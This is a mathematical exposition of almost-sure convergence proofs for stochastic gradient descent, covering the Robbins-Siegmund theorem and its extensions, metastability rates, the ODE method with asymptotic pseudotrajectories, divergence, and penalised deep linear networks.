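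The part of the proof after Doob's theorem treats each run separately. So if the sums of $a_n$ and $c_n$ are finite in only some of the runs, $V_n$ still converges in almost all of those. *Vector generalizations of the Robbins-Siegmund theorem and stochastic gradient descent with delays* (Mahajan, Niculescu and Vidyasagar, 2026) states the theorem in this form.

### One minimiser

Suppose that $f$ is strongly convex with constant $\mu$, that its gradient is Lipschitz with constant $L$, and that the gradient noise has conditional variance at most $\sigma^2$. Let $\theta^*$ be the minimiser and take $V_n = \|\theta_n - \theta^*\|^2$. Expanding the square after one SGD step gives

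$$V_{n+1} = V_n - 2\gamma_n\, g_n\cdot(\theta_n - \theta^*) + \gamma_n^2\|g_n\|^2.$$

Now average over the $n$-th draw. In the middle term, $g_n$ becomes $\nabla f(\theta_n)$. Strong convexity, applied once from $\theta_n$ to $\theta^*$ and once in the other direction, gives $\nabla f(\theta_n)\cdot(\theta_n - \theta^*) \ge \mu V_n$. In the last term, the average of $\|g_n\|^2$ is the squared length of the true gradient plus the variance of the noise, at most $L^2V_n + \sigma^2$. Hence

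$$\mathbb E[V_{n+1} \mid \mathcal F_n] \le (1 + L^2\gamma_n^2)\,V_n - 2\mu\gamma_n V_n + \sigma^2\gamma_n^2.$$

This is the inequality of the theorem with $a_n = L^2\gamma_n^2$, $b_n = 2\mu\gamma_nV_n$ and $c_n = \sigma^2\gamma_n^2$. The squared step sizes have a finite sum, so $a_n$ and $c_n$ do too. The theorem then shows that the squared distances $V_n$ converge to a finite limit $V_\infty$ and that $\sum_n \gamma_n V_n < \infty$.

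This limit is zero because the step sizes have an infinite sum. If $V_\infty$ were positive in some run, $V_n$ would exceed $V_\infty/2$ from some step $N$ on, so $\sum_n\gamma_nV_n \ge (V_\infty/2)\sum_{n\ge N}\gamma_n = \infty$. That contradicts the second conclusion of the theorem, so $V_\infty = 0$ and $\theta_n \to \theta^*$ almost surely. With steps like $1/n^2$, the first half of the argument still shows that the distance to the minimiser converges, but the limit need not be zero.

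For the data 1, 2 and 6 with batches of one example, the inequality is an equality:

$$\mathbb E[V_{n+1} \mid \mathcal F_n] = (1-\gamma_n)^2 V_n + \tfrac{14}{3}\gamma_n^2.$$

With steps $1/n$, if a run is within 0.15 of the mean at step 100, its squared distance from the mean increases in expectation at the next step, so $V_n$ is not a supermartingale. But the errors $\frac{14}{3n^2}$ sum to only about 7.7 over infinitely many steps.

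The proof works without strong convexity, provided that $\nabla f(\theta)\cdot(\theta-\theta^*)$ stays above some positive number on every ring $\varepsilon \le \|\theta-\theta^*\| \le 1/\varepsilon$. If $V_\infty$ were positive, the run would eventually stay inside such a ring, and the sum of the $b_n$ would again be infinite. The loss $\sqrt{1+\theta^2}$, whose curvature tends to zero far from its minimum, meets this condition. Neri and Powell (2024), in *A Quantitative Robbins-Siegmund Theorem*, describe the standard convergence proof for the Robbins-Monro method in these terms.

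The proof depends on the starting point only through $V_1$, which can have any finite value. Two runs from different starting points therefore converge to $\theta^*$, so the distance between them tends to zero, even if they use different data.

The case where $a_n = 0$ and $V_n$ contracts in expectation in proportion to the step size is common enough that *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) formalises it separately. If $\mathbb E[V_{n+1}\mid\mathcal F_n] \le (1-\gamma_n)V_n + C\gamma_n^2$ for some constant $C$, and the steps are Robbins-Monro, then $V_n \to 0$ almost surely. The paper uses this result as a step towards computer-checkable convergence proofs for reinforcement learning algorithms.

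### Many minimisers

If $f$ is convex but has more than one minimiser, there is no single point from which to measure the distance. Geiersbach and Pflug (2018), in *Projected Stochastic Gradients for Convex Constrained Problems in Hilbert Spaces*, apply the theorem to every minimiser $u$ in turn, with $V_n = \|\theta_n - u\|^2$. Convexity gives $\nabla f(\theta_n)\cdot(\theta_n-u) \ge f(\theta_n) - f^*$, where $f^*$ is the minimum of the loss. They let the mean square of the gradient estimate grow at most quadratically with the distance from the origin, which means that it is at most $M + M'V_n$ for some constants $M$ and $M'$ that depend on $u$. The same expansion as before then gives

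$$\mathbb E[V_{n+1} \mid \mathcal F_n] \le (1 + M'\gamma_n^2)\,V_n - 2\gamma_n\bigl(f(\theta_n) - f^*\bigr) + M\gamma_n^2.$$

So, almost surely, the distance from $\theta_n$ to $u$ converges and $\sum_n \gamma_n(f(\theta_n) - f^*)$ is finite. Since the step sizes $\gamma_n$ sum to infinity, the loss must come arbitrarily close to $f^*$ infinitely often.

The distance to $u$ may converge to a positive number, so its convergence does not show that $\theta_n$ converges to a point. It does show that the run stays bounded. If the parameters are finite-dimensional, the steps at which the loss approaches $f^*$ therefore contain a subsequence along which $\theta_n$ converges to some point $\bar\theta$. The loss at $\bar\theta$ is $f^*$, so $\bar\theta$ is a minimiser, and the distance from the run to $\bar\theta$ also converges. This distance tends to zero along the subsequence, so it tends to zero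 along the whole run.

The proof still has a gap. For each fixed $u$, the distance converges outside a set of runs of probability zero, but this set can depend on $u$, and $\bar\theta$ differs from run to run. There may be uncountably many minimisers, and a union of uncountably many sets of probability zero can have positive probability. Combettes and Pesquet (2014), in *Stochastic Quasi-Fejér Block-Coordinate Fixed Point Iterations with Random Sweeping*, close this gap by choosing a countable set of minimisers with members arbitrarily close to every minimiser. Outside a single set of runs of probability zero, the distance to every member of this countable set converges. In any of the remaining runs, let $u$ be any minimiser and $z$ a member of the countable set near it. The distances from $\theta_n$ to $u$ and to $z$ differ by at most $\|u-z\|$, and the distance to $z$ converges, so the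 distance to $u$ cannot keep fluctuating by more than $2\|u-z\|$. Since $z$ can be arbitrarily close to $u$, the distance to $u$ converges too.

Each run therefore converges to a single minimiser, but which one can depend on the start as well as on the noise. Suppose there are two parameters, the data are 0 and 2, and the loss on example $z$ is $\frac12(\theta_1+\theta_2-z)^2$, where subscripts now denote coordinates. The minimisers form the line $\theta_1+\theta_2 = 1$. The two coordinates of every gradient estimate are equal, so $\theta_1-\theta_2$ never changes and the start alone determines the end point. A run from $(0,0)$ converges to $(0.5, 0.5)$, and a run from $(3,1)$ converges to $(1.5,-0.5)$.

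Geiersbach and Pflug's theorem is more general than this sketch. It covers infinitely many dimensions (with a weaker notion of convergence), constraints on the parameters, and gradients that are not Lipschitz. It also allows biased gradient estimates, provided that the biases, multiplied by the step sizes, have a finite sum. *Convergence of the Iterates of the Stochastic Proximal Gradient Method* (2026) proves almost-sure convergence to a solution for a sum of two convex functions, one of them smooth, without any control on the variance of the noise.

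### Losses that are not convex

Without convexity, a step against the gradient can lead away from the nearest minimum, so distances are no longer useful. The loss itself takes their place. Let $\bar f$ be a lower bound on $f$ and $V_n = f(\theta_n) - \bar f$. If the gradient is Lipschitz with constant $L$, then

$$f(y) \le f(x) + \nabla f(x)\cdot(y-x) + \frac L2\|y-x\|^2,$$

because on the way from $x$ to $y$ the gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance covered. Put $x = \theta_n$ and $y = \theta_{n+1}$, average over the $n$-th draw, and bound the variance of the noise by $CV_n + D$ as Li and Milzarek do. The result is

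$$\mathbb E[V_{n+1} \mid \mathcal F_n] \le \Bigl(1 + \frac{LC}{2}\gamma_n^2\Bigr)V_n - \gamma_n\Bigl(1 - \frac{L\gamma_n}{2}\Bigr)\|\nabla f(\theta_n)\|^2 + \frac{LD}{2}\gamma_n^2.$$

The steps tend to zero, so from some point on $\gamma_n \le 1/L$ and the decrease is at least $\frac12\gamma_n\|\nabla f(\theta_n)\|^2$. Starting the theorem there shows that the loss converges almost surely to a finite limit and that

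$$\sum_n \gamma_n\|\nabla f(\theta_n)\|^2 < \infty.$$

Because the step sizes have an infinite sum, the gradient norm must fall below any given $\varepsilon > 0$ infinitely often. The finite sum of step size times squared gradient norm does not alone prevent the gradient from growing again in between. With step sizes $1/n$, for example, a squared gradient norm of 1 at iterations 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would add only $1 + \frac12 + \frac14 + \dots = 2$ to that sum.

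The Lipschitz gradient rules this out. Suppose the gradient norm rises from below $\varepsilon/2$ to above $\varepsilon$ infinitely often. On each climb the gradient changes by at least $\varepsilon/2$, so the parameters move by at least $\varepsilon/(2L)$. Noise accounts for a vanishing part of this movement, since the accumulated noise $\sum_k\gamma_k\xi_k$ is a martingale that converges almost surely. The rest must come from the true gradient, whose norm is at most $\varepsilon$ during the climb, so the climb takes at least about $1/(2L)$ of algorithmic time. Over that time the squared gradient norm is at least $\varepsilon^2/4$. Each late climb therefore adds at least about $\varepsilon^2/(8L)$ to the sum above, and infinitely many climbs would make it infinite. Hence the gradient norm tends to zero along the whole run.

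Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis (2000), in *Gradient Convergence in Gradient Methods with Errors*, give this argument for non-random errors. For random noise they prove a stronger result, which does not assume that the loss has a lower bound. Either $f(\theta_n)$ tends to minus infinity, or it converges and the gradient tends to zero. Without a lower bound there is no non-negative $V_n$, so the Robbins-Siegmund theorem does not apply directly. They instead divide the run into periods and show that whenever the gradient is large, it stays large long enough to lower the loss by more than the noise can raise it. Earlier proofs of this supermartingale type had either assumed more, such as a bounded gradient, or shown only that the gradient becomes small infinitely often.

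Their result for non-random errors also covers a method that goes through the data in a fixed order. One pass amounts to a single step of ordinary gradient descent plus an error, which arises because the parameters change during the pass. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis bound this error by a multiple of the step size. The update multiplies the error by the step size again, so each pass contributes an error of order $\gamma_n^2$, and these contributions have a finite sum.

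This proof contains no information about which critical points a run approaches, a question that a later section takes up.

### Why there is no rate, and what can replace it

The theorem gives no bound on how long convergence takes. It covers every non-random, nonnegative sequence that never increases, with $a_n$, $b_n$ and $c_n$ all zero. Such a sequence can stay at 1 for any number of steps and then drop to 0, so no bound can hold for every sequence the theorem covers.

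When the loss is strongly convex, $b_n$ is proportional to $V_n$ itself, which is enough to derive explicit rates. *An abstract effective convergence theorem for stochastic processes* (2025) treats a general class of methods whose solution is unique in a suitably strong sense, and *Nearly Tight Almost Sure Convergence Rates for the Last iterate of SGD* (2026) gives nearly matching upper and lower bounds for convex losses.

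Neri and Powell look for information that is available without any such assumption. Consider again a non-increasing sequence that starts at 1 and stays non-negative. It can drop by 0.1 or more on at most ten non-overlapping stretches of steps. So if we choose eleven non-overlapping stretches in advance, however long, the sequence must change by less than 0.1 on at least one of them, though we cannot tell which. This kind of convergence, on some long but finite stretch, is called metastability.

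The random version involves a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a probability $\lambda$. Neri and Powell prove that, among the first $N$ stretches of any such list, there is one on which $V_n$ fluctuates by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability less than $\lambda$. For a non-negative supermartingale whose starting value has expectation below $K$ (with $K > 1$), $N$ is about

$$200\left(\frac{K}{\lambda\varepsilon}\right)^2.$$

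The bound for the full Robbins-Siegmund theorem has the same form, with $K$ replaced by a larger number. Besides what $K$ depends on, this number depends only on how large the product of the factors $1+a_n$ and the sum of the $c_n$ are likely to be.

These bounds are very large. With $K = 2$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, the formula gives 32 million stretches. If each is twice as long as the one before, the last ends after about $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ steps.

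The bound on the decreases is more useful in practice. Neri and Powell give an explicit number $\chi$, of order $1/\lambda$ if the sums of $a_n$ and $c_n$ have fixed bounds, such that $\sum_n b_n$ exceeds $\chi$ with probability less than $\lambda$. In the non-convex case with steps of at most $1/L$, the sum of the $b_n$ grows by at least $\varepsilon^2/2$ per unit of algorithmic time while the gradient norm is at least $\varepsilon$. With probability above $1-\lambda$, the gradient norm therefore falls below $\varepsilon$ at least once before algorithmic time $2\chi/\varepsilon^2$. For steps like $1/n$, algorithmic time grows only like $\ln n$, so the bound on the number of steps is exponential in $1/\varepsilon^2$. The result does not guarantee that the gradient stays small afterwards.

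A follow-up, *Generalized fluctuation bounds for stochastic algorithms in the presence of compactness* (2026), weakens the theorem's assumption as well as its conclusion, requiring only a finite, approximate form of the almost-supermartingale inequality.

### Errors that are only square-summable

In some algorithms the additive error shrinks like the step size instead of its square:

$$\mathbb E[V_{n+1} \mid \mathcal F_n] \le (1-\alpha\gamma_n)V_n + \beta\gamma_n,$$

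with positive constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Under the Robbins-Monro conditions these errors have an infinite sum, and only their squares have a finite one. If $V_n$ is not random, it still settles into the interval from 0 to $\beta/\alpha$, because above $\beta/\alpha$ the contraction outweighs the error.

Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning*, show that this can fail for random sequences. In their example the steps are $\gamma_n = (n+1)^{-3/4}$, counted from $n = 0$, and

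$$V_{n+1} = (1-\gamma_n)V_n + X_{n+1}, \qquad V_0 = 0,$$

where the $X_{n+1}$ are independent. Each equals $(n+1)^{1/4}$ with probability $1/(n+1)$ and 0 otherwise. Its mean is exactly $\gamma_n$, so the inequality holds with $\alpha = \beta = 1$. Spikes with these probabilities never stop, as in the earlier example of a sequence that converges in probability but not almost surely, and here they also grow in size. Almost every run is unbounded, although the expected value of $V_n$ is 1 at every step after the start.

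Liu and colleagues exclude such spikes by limiting how far $V_n$ can move in one step:

$$|V_{n+1} - V_n| \le B\gamma_n(V_n + 1)$$

for some constant $B$. With this condition, the distance from $V_n$ to the interval $[0, \beta/\alpha]$ tends to zero almost surely. Their proof applies the original theorem to the square of the excess $u_n = \max(V_n - \beta/\alpha,\, 0)$. When $V_n$ is above the interval, its average change is at most $-\alpha\gamma_nu_n$, so the error of order $\gamma_n$ has disappeared into the shift by $\beta/\alpha$. Squaring leaves a new error, but it comes from the square of the increment and is of order $\gamma_n^2$, which has a finite sum. The argument from the strongly convex case then shows that $u_n \to 0$.

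Convergence to an interval is weaker than convergence to a point, since $V_n$ may keep moving inside the interval, but it is often the best possible result for the intended application. Liu and colleagues study linear Q-learning, which uses a linear function to estimate the long-run value of actions from experience. This algorithm can diverge, and under suitable conditions it stays bounded but may not converge. Liu and colleagues derive the first almost-sure rate at which it approaches a bounded set.

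The same inequality arises for SGD with a persistent bias. Suppose the loss is strongly convex, the noise is bounded, and the gradient estimates have a bias of length at most $\delta$. The bias adds at most $2\gamma_n\delta\sqrt{V_n}$ to the expected squared distance, which is at most $\gamma_n(\mu V_n + \delta^2/\mu)$. The first term cancels half of the contraction $2\mu\gamma_nV_n$, and the second leaves an error of order $\gamma_n$. The extended theorem then implies that the run ends within $\delta/\mu$ of the minimiser. In the three-number example, a programming error that adds 0.1 to every gradient estimate moves the end point from 3 to 2.9, so the bound is attained.

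### Delayed gradients

When many machines train one model, a gradient may arrive several steps after the parameters it belongs to. Mahajan and colleagues consider the recursion

$$\theta_{n+1} = \theta_n - \gamma_n\Bigl[\sum_{k=0}^m \lambda_{n,k}\nabla f(\theta_{n-k}) + \xi_n\Bigr],$$

where $m$ is the longest possible delay and the weights $\lambda_{n,k}$ are non-negative, add up to one, and may be random. An old gradient differs from the current one by at most $L$ times the distance that the parameters have moved since. That distance is the sum of at most $m$ recent steps. Its square is therefore of the order of the squared step sizes, but it also depends on the loss at earlier steps. With $V_n = f(\theta_n) - f^*$, this leads to

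$$\mathbb E[V_{n+1} \mid \mathcal F_n] \le V_n + \sum_{d} a_{n,d}V_{n-d} - b_n + c_n,$$

where the sum runs over delays up to $2m$. The original theorem does not allow past values on the right-hand side.

The remedy is to collect the recent values in a vector. If only one past value appears, this vector is $X_n = (V_{n-1}, V_n)$ and the inequality becomes

$$\mathbb E[X_{n+1} \mid \mathcal F_n] \le \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ a_{n,1} & 1 + a_{n,0}\end{pmatrix} X_n - \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ b_n\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ c_n\end{pmatrix},$$

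separately in each coordinate. The scalar proof would now divide by the product of all past matrices. But the inverse of this matrix has a negative entry, and multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it.

Mahajan and colleagues multiply by the product of all future matrices instead. Let $Q_n$ be the matrix at step $n$, and let $\Psi_n$ be the infinite product of the matrices from step $n$ on, with later factors on the left. All entries of $\Psi_n$ are non-negative, so multiplying by it preserves inequalities. Since $\Psi_{n+1}Q_n = \Psi_n$, $Q_n$ disappears from the inequality for $\Psi_nX_n$, and the original theorem applies to each coordinate. Because $\Psi_n$ depends on future matrices, it must not be random, so they first replace the coefficients $a_{n,d}$ by non-random upper bounds with finite sums. These finite sums also ensure that the infinite product converges. As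 $n$ grows, $\Psi_n$ approaches the matrix that copies the latest value $V_n$ into every coordinate, so $V_n$ converges because $\Psi_nX_n$ does.

For SGD with bounded delays, the proof assumes that the loss attains its minimum, that its gradient is Lipschitz, and that the noise has mean zero given the past. If the squared step sizes have a finite sum, both on their own and when each is multiplied by the bound on the noise variance at that step, the loss stays bounded almost surely. If the step sizes also have an infinite sum, and the gradient can be small only where the loss is close to its minimum, the loss converges to that minimum and the gradient to zero. On a strongly convex loss, the parameters then converge to the unique minimiser from any starting values. The step-size conditions and the limit are the same as for SGD without delays.

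## The ODE method

The Robbins-Siegmund proof depends on finding a number that falls on average at every step. The ODE method instead compares a whole stretch of an SGD run with the solution of an ordinary differential equation (ODE), and then uses the behaviour of the equation to work out where the run can end. For SGD the equation is the gradient flow,

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla f(\theta),$$

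whose solutions move downhill continuously and without noise.

The method comes from control engineering. In 1970 Lennart Ljung, then a PhD student in Lund, began simulating self-learning classifiers, which sometimes converged and sometimes diverged for no clear reason (Ljung, 1986, *This Week's Citation Classic*). *Analysis of Recursive Stochastic Algorithms* (Ljung, 1976; journal version 1977) gave the general theory. It covers more than SGD, because the data may depend on earlier parameter values, as they do when a controller learns while it runs. Harold Kushner and Dean Clark proved the results again with other tools in a 1978 book. *A Dynamical System Approach to Stochastic Approximations* (Benaïm, 1996) removed the restriction to ODEs with simple behaviour, and *Dynamics of stochastic approximation algorithms* (Benaïm, 1999) is a 68-page account of the subject.

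### The run on the clock of algorithmic time

Put $\theta_1$ at time 0 and $\theta_{n+1}$ at the algorithmic time $\tau_n = \gamma_1 + \dots + \gamma_n$, and join neighbouring points by straight lines. The result is a continuous path $\Theta(t)$. During the $n$-th step the parameters change by $-\gamma_n g_n$ in a time $\gamma_n$, so the velocity of the path is

$$-g_n = -\nabla f(\theta_n) - \xi_n.$$

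When time is measured by the sum of the step sizes, the step size cancels out of the path's velocity, so smaller steps do not slow the path down. They put more draws into each unit of time, which gives more averaging. With steps $1/n$, a window of length 1 that starts after step 1,000 contains about 1,700 steps, and one that starts after step 1,000,000 contains about 1.7 million.

Ljung argues informally that the parameters hardly change over a short window late in the run, so the true gradients in that window are nearly equal. Weighted by the step sizes, they add up to roughly the gradient times the elapsed time, while the noise terms largely cancel. The path should therefore follow the gradient flow.

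### The gap over one window

Suppose that the run and the flow lines that start on it stay in a ball where the gradient is $L$-Lipschitz with norm at most $G$. Let $s$ be the time of some iterate, and let $y(t)$ be the gradient flow on the window $[s, s+T]$ with $y(s) = \Theta(s)$.

Write $\bar\theta(u)$ for the parameters at the beginning of the step under way at time $u$, and $N(s,t)$ for the accumulated noise, the sum of $\gamma_k\xi_k$ over the steps between $s$ and $t$ (an unfinished step counts in proportion). Then

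$$\Theta(t) = \Theta(s) - \int_s^t \nabla f(\bar\theta(u))\,du - N(s,t), \qquad y(t) = \Theta(s) - \int_s^t \nabla f(y(u))\,du.$$

Let $E(t) = \|\Theta(t) - y(t)\|$ be the gap, and $\Delta$ the largest value of $\|N(s,t)\|$ in the window. Subtracting the two equations gives

$$E(t) \le L\int_s^t \|\bar\theta(u) - y(u)\|\,du + \Delta.$$

The distance inside the integral is at most $E(u)$ plus the distance from $\bar\theta(u)$ to $\Theta(u)$, which lie on the same step. If $\hat\gamma$ is the largest step size in the window, the true gradient moves the path by at most $G\hat\gamma$ during one step. The noise moves it by at most $2\Delta$, since the noise of one step is the difference between two values of $N$. Hence

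$$E(t) \le A + L\int_s^t E(u)\,du, \qquad A = LTG\hat\gamma + (1 + 2LT)\Delta.$$

Gronwall's inequality turns a bound of this kind, in which the unknown appears on both sides, into an explicit one. Call the right-hand side $R(t)$. It starts at $A$, and its derivative is $L E(t)$, which is at most $L R(t)$, so it cannot grow faster than an exponential with rate $L$. Therefore

$$\|\Theta(t) - y(t)\| \le \bigl[LTG\hat\gamma + (1+2LT)\Delta\bigr]\,e^{LT} \qquad\text{for } s \le t \le s+T.$$

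Benaïm proves a bound of the same form. The first term in the brackets is the error from moving in discrete steps, the second is the noise, and the exponential accounts for the flow pushing nearby points apart. With $L = 1$, the exponential is 2.7 for a window of length 1 and about 22,000 for a window of length 10, so the argument has to fix the window length $T$ first and then look at later and later windows.

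### Why both errors vanish

The discretisation error goes to zero because the step sizes do. The accumulated noise $\sum_k \gamma_k\xi_k$ is a martingale, and it converges almost surely if the conditional variance of the noise is bounded and the squared step sizes have a finite sum, as in the quadratic case. Its late partial sums then differ very little from each other, so $\Delta$ tends to zero almost surely. If the variance is bounded only while the run stays in a given ball, we can freeze the sum when the run leaves the ball, as in the proof of the Robbins-Siegmund theorem.

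In the example with the data 1, 2 and 6 and steps $1/n$, the noise accumulated over a window of length 1 has a standard deviation of 0.054 if the window starts after step 1,000 and 0.0017 if it starts after step 1,000,000.

Because the step sizes sum to infinity, the path continues for all time. If the sum were finite, the path would end at a finite time, and there would be no arbitrarily late time windows to consider.

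The method needs less than a convergent noise series. Convergence makes the accumulated noise vanish over all future time at once, but the bound involves only windows of fixed length. The noise over such windows can still vanish with larger steps if it rarely takes extreme values, as the next section explains. Kushner and Clark also did without the Lipschitz constant. Their lemma, as Benaïm quotes it, shifts the path back so that later and later times become time zero. Every sequence of these shifted paths has a subsequence that converges on every bounded time interval, and the limit always solves the ODE.

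### Asymptotic pseudotrajectories and where they end

Let $\Phi_h(x)$ be the point that the gradient flow reaches after time $h$ from $x$. A continuous path $X$ is an asymptotic pseudotrajectory of the flow if, for every $T > 0$,

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\ \sup_{0\le h\le T} \bigl\|X(t+h) - \Phi_h(X(t))\bigr\| = 0.$$

Benaïm and Hirsch (1996) introduced the term "asymptotic pseudotrajectory" in *Asymptotic Pseudotrajectories*. By the window estimate, a bounded SGD run with Robbins-Monro steps is almost surely an asymptotic pseudotrajectory.

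The limit set of a path is the set of points it comes arbitrarily close to at arbitrarily late times. If the path converges, the limit set is a single point, and if it settles into circling, the limit set is the circle. By the limit-set theorem, the limit set of a bounded asymptotic pseudotrajectory is closed, bounded, connected and internally chain transitive, and the flow maps it onto itself.

Chain transitivity is a weak form of recurrence. A set is internally chain transitive if, for every $\delta > 0$ and $T > 0$, a finite chain leads from any of its points to any other. Each step of the chain follows the flow from a point of the set for at least a time $T$, then jumps a distance of less than $\delta$ to another point of the set.

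Benaïm gives the example of a flow on a circle that always turns the same way but is at rest at two opposite points. A particle released between them creeps towards the next rest point and never passes it. If the particle can also make tiny hops, it can get over each rest point and travel all the way round, so the whole circle is chain transitive although no flow line goes round it. By contrast, a marble released on the side of a valley rolls to the bottom, and millimetre hops, each followed by a long wait, never bring it back up. Points on the hillside therefore cannot belong to a chain-transitive set.

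The theorem holds because a late piece of the run is nearly a chain. If we cut the path into pieces of length between $T$ and $2T$, each late piece follows the flow from its first point up to a small mismatch, which serves as the hop. The run keeps returning close to every point of its limit set, so these pieces connect any limit point to any other. They lie only near the limit set, but a compactness argument gives chains inside it. Benaïm also proves that, conversely, every connected internally chain-recurrent set, meaning one in which such chains connect each point to itself, is the limit set of some recursion that satisfies the same assumptions. The theorem therefore cannot be strengthened without further assumptions on the flow.

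### From the limit set to the critical points

Along the gradient flow the loss changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt} f(\theta(t)) = -\|\nabla f(\theta(t))\|^2,$$

so it falls strictly except at critical points. A limit set that contained a non-critical point $p$ would need chains that start at $p$, go downhill, and climb back to $p$ by small hops alone. Each hop gains very little height, but a chain may contain any number of them, so the argument has to exclude a slow climb.

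Suppose some level $c$ strictly between $f(\Phi_T(p))$ and $f(p)$ is not a critical value, so that no critical point has loss $c$. After time $T$, the flow has taken every point of the limit set with loss at most $c$ strictly below $c$, because points at level $c$ are not critical and their loss falls. Since the limit set is closed and bounded, all these points end up below $c$ by at least some fixed margin. If $\delta$ is small enough that no hop raises the loss by more than this margin, a chain that has dropped below $c$ never rises above it again and cannot return to $p$. So every point of the limit set is critical.

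The proof needs a suitable level $c$ between any two heights, so the critical values must not fill an interval. This holds if there are finitely many critical values. It also holds, by Sard's theorem, if the loss has at least as many continuous derivatives as there are parameters. That is a strong requirement with a million parameters, but polynomials and networks built from infinitely differentiable functions satisfy it. Networks with kinks, such as those that use $\max(0,x)$, do not. Some condition is necessary because a function with one continuous derivative can take different values along a connected set of critical points.

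The same assumption implies that the loss converges. The limit set is connected, so if the loss took two different values on it, it would also take every value in between. All of these would be critical values, which the assumption rules out. The run therefore approaches a connected set of critical points that all have the same loss. If the critical points are isolated, that set is a single point and the parameters converge to it.

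The classical form of the method is local. If a run returns infinitely often to a closed, bounded part of the basin of attraction of an asymptotically stable point, it converges to that point. One visit is not enough, since a large noise term can still carry the run out again. A run that keeps coming back has a limit point in the basin, and from there the flow leads to the stable point, where small hops cannot carry the run away.

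### When the iterates escape

Everything so far assumes that the iterates stay bounded. If they do not, $L$ and $G$ may grow without limit from window to window, and the limit set may be empty.

SGD can diverge even when the gradient flow is stable. For example, $f(\theta) = \theta^4/4$ has gradient $\theta^3$, and its gradient flow converges to the minimum at 0 from every starting point. With steps $1/n$ and no noise, SGD from $\theta_1 = 2$ moves to $-6$, then 102, then $-353{,}634$, because the gradient grows faster than the steps shrink. From $\theta_1 = 1$, it reaches the minimum in one step. The Robbins-Monro conditions hold in both cases, so convergence here depends on the starting point even though the minimiser is unique.

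If the gradient is Lipschitz everywhere and the loss tends to infinity in every direction, the Robbins-Siegmund theorem shows that the loss converges, which gives the missing bound on the parameters. Benaïm gives a criterion for general ODEs with a Lipschitz right-hand side. It requires a function $V$ that tends to infinity in every direction and falls by at least a fixed amount over some fixed time along every flow line that starts outside a certain ball. Late in the run, the window error is too small to cancel that drop.

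Moving the parameters back into a fixed box whenever they leave it also keeps them bounded. However, this changes the differential equation at the boundary of the box and can create limits where the gradient is not zero. In the three-number example, a box from $-1$ to 1 makes every run converge to 1, where the gradient is $-2$.

Ljung's theorems imply that, for losses with isolated critical points, the parameters tend either to a local minimum or to infinity. A later section discusses how this exclusion of saddles relies on the noise.

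Patel, Zhang and Tian (2022), in *Global Convergence and Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, study convergence without assuming boundedness or a global Lipschitz constant. They show that the usual assumptions fail for very simple models, including a chain of four weights with a sigmoid output, a small recurrent network, and Poisson regression (a standard model for counts). In each case the gradient is not globally Lipschitz and the variance of the noise is unbounded. Their own assumptions are local. In the simplest case, the gradient is Lipschitz and the mean square of the gradient estimate is bounded on every ball, with constants that may depend on the ball. They state that with probability one a run either converges to a critical point or moves off to infinity.

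For runs that stay bounded, the proof applies the Robbins-Siegmund theorem to the loss, set to zero from the moment the run leaves a given ball. It follows that the loss converges and the gradient tends to zero. The iterates need not converge to a single point under these assumptions. For example, the loss could have a ring of minima and a smooth spiral groove that winds towards it infinitely often. Gradient descent without noise, which the assumptions allow, can follow the groove forever and approach the whole ring rather than one point on it.

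To handle runs that go to infinity, Patel and colleagues add an assumption that bounds the size of the noise and the local variation of the gradient in terms of the loss and the gradient. Then the loss converges almost surely even if the parameters diverge, and the gradient comes arbitrarily close to zero. If the loss also tends to infinity in every direction, as in linear regression, the parameters must stay bounded. Patel and colleagues concede that they have no simple interpretation of the added assumption, but it excludes the quartic loss above, where the loss itself goes to infinity.

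### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn, $x \mapsto W_N\cdots W_1x$ with $N \ge 2$. It can represent only linear functions, but its squared loss is not convex in the weights, so theorists use it as a test case for deep learning. Nguegnang, Bah and colleagues prove the first almost-sure convergence theorem for SGD on such networks in this setting in *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Learning Linear Neural Networks* (October 2026).

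The loss is a polynomial of degree $2N$ in the weights. If all the weights grow by a factor $r$, its gradient can grow like $r^{2N-1}$, which is at least cubic, so no global Lipschitz constant exists. The quartic example shows what can then go wrong. Nguegnang and colleagues therefore add a penalty on large weights,

$$\lambda\Bigl(\tfrac12\|W\|^2\Bigr)^{\beta}, \qquad \lambda > 0,\ \beta \ge N,$$

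where $\|W\|$ is the root of the sum of all squared weights. They bound the iterates by comparing two forces. At $\|W\| = r$, the penalty pulls the weights towards zero with strength $\lambda\beta 2^{1-\beta}r^{2\beta-1}$. The data gradient of any mini-batch has length at most

$$\sqrt N\,(P\,r^{2N-1} + Q\,r^{N-1}),$$

where $P$ and $Q$ depend only on the data and the batch size. If $\beta > N$, the pull wins beyond some radius $M$. If $\beta = N$, the leading powers are equal and $\lambda$ has to be large enough.

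A step that points inward can still overshoot if it is too long, so the step sizes need an upper bound. Nguegnang and colleagues choose one that ensures the penalty alone shrinks the weights without reversing their sign. A step from outside radius $M$ then cannot increase $\|W\|$, and a step from inside adds at most a fixed amount $B$. By induction, $\|W\|$ never exceeds the larger of its starting value and $M + B$, whatever the sequence of mini-batches. A second version of the bound adapts to the current size of the weights, which allows longer steps when they are small.

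The rest follows the general method. Let the step sizes be the ceiling times a sequence of numbers between 0 and 1 that satisfies the Robbins-Monro conditions. Then the run is almost surely an asymptotic pseudotrajectory, and Sard's theorem shows that the set of critical values has measure zero. Therefore the penalised loss converges, and both its gradient and the distance from the weights to the set of critical points tend to zero.

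The fixed ceiling can be very low. In one experiment with three layers, $\beta = 5$ and $\lambda = 10^{-5}$, Nguegnang and colleagues obtain $M = 11.97$ and $B = 5.98$, which by their formula give a ceiling of about $3\times10^{-5}$. If the steps fall like $1/n$ from there, a million steps cover only about 0.0004 units of algorithmic time, so the weights would hardly move from their starting point. In other runs they used much larger steps, $0.9/(1+k)^{0.4}$, whose squares have an infinite sum, and the weights still stayed bounded.

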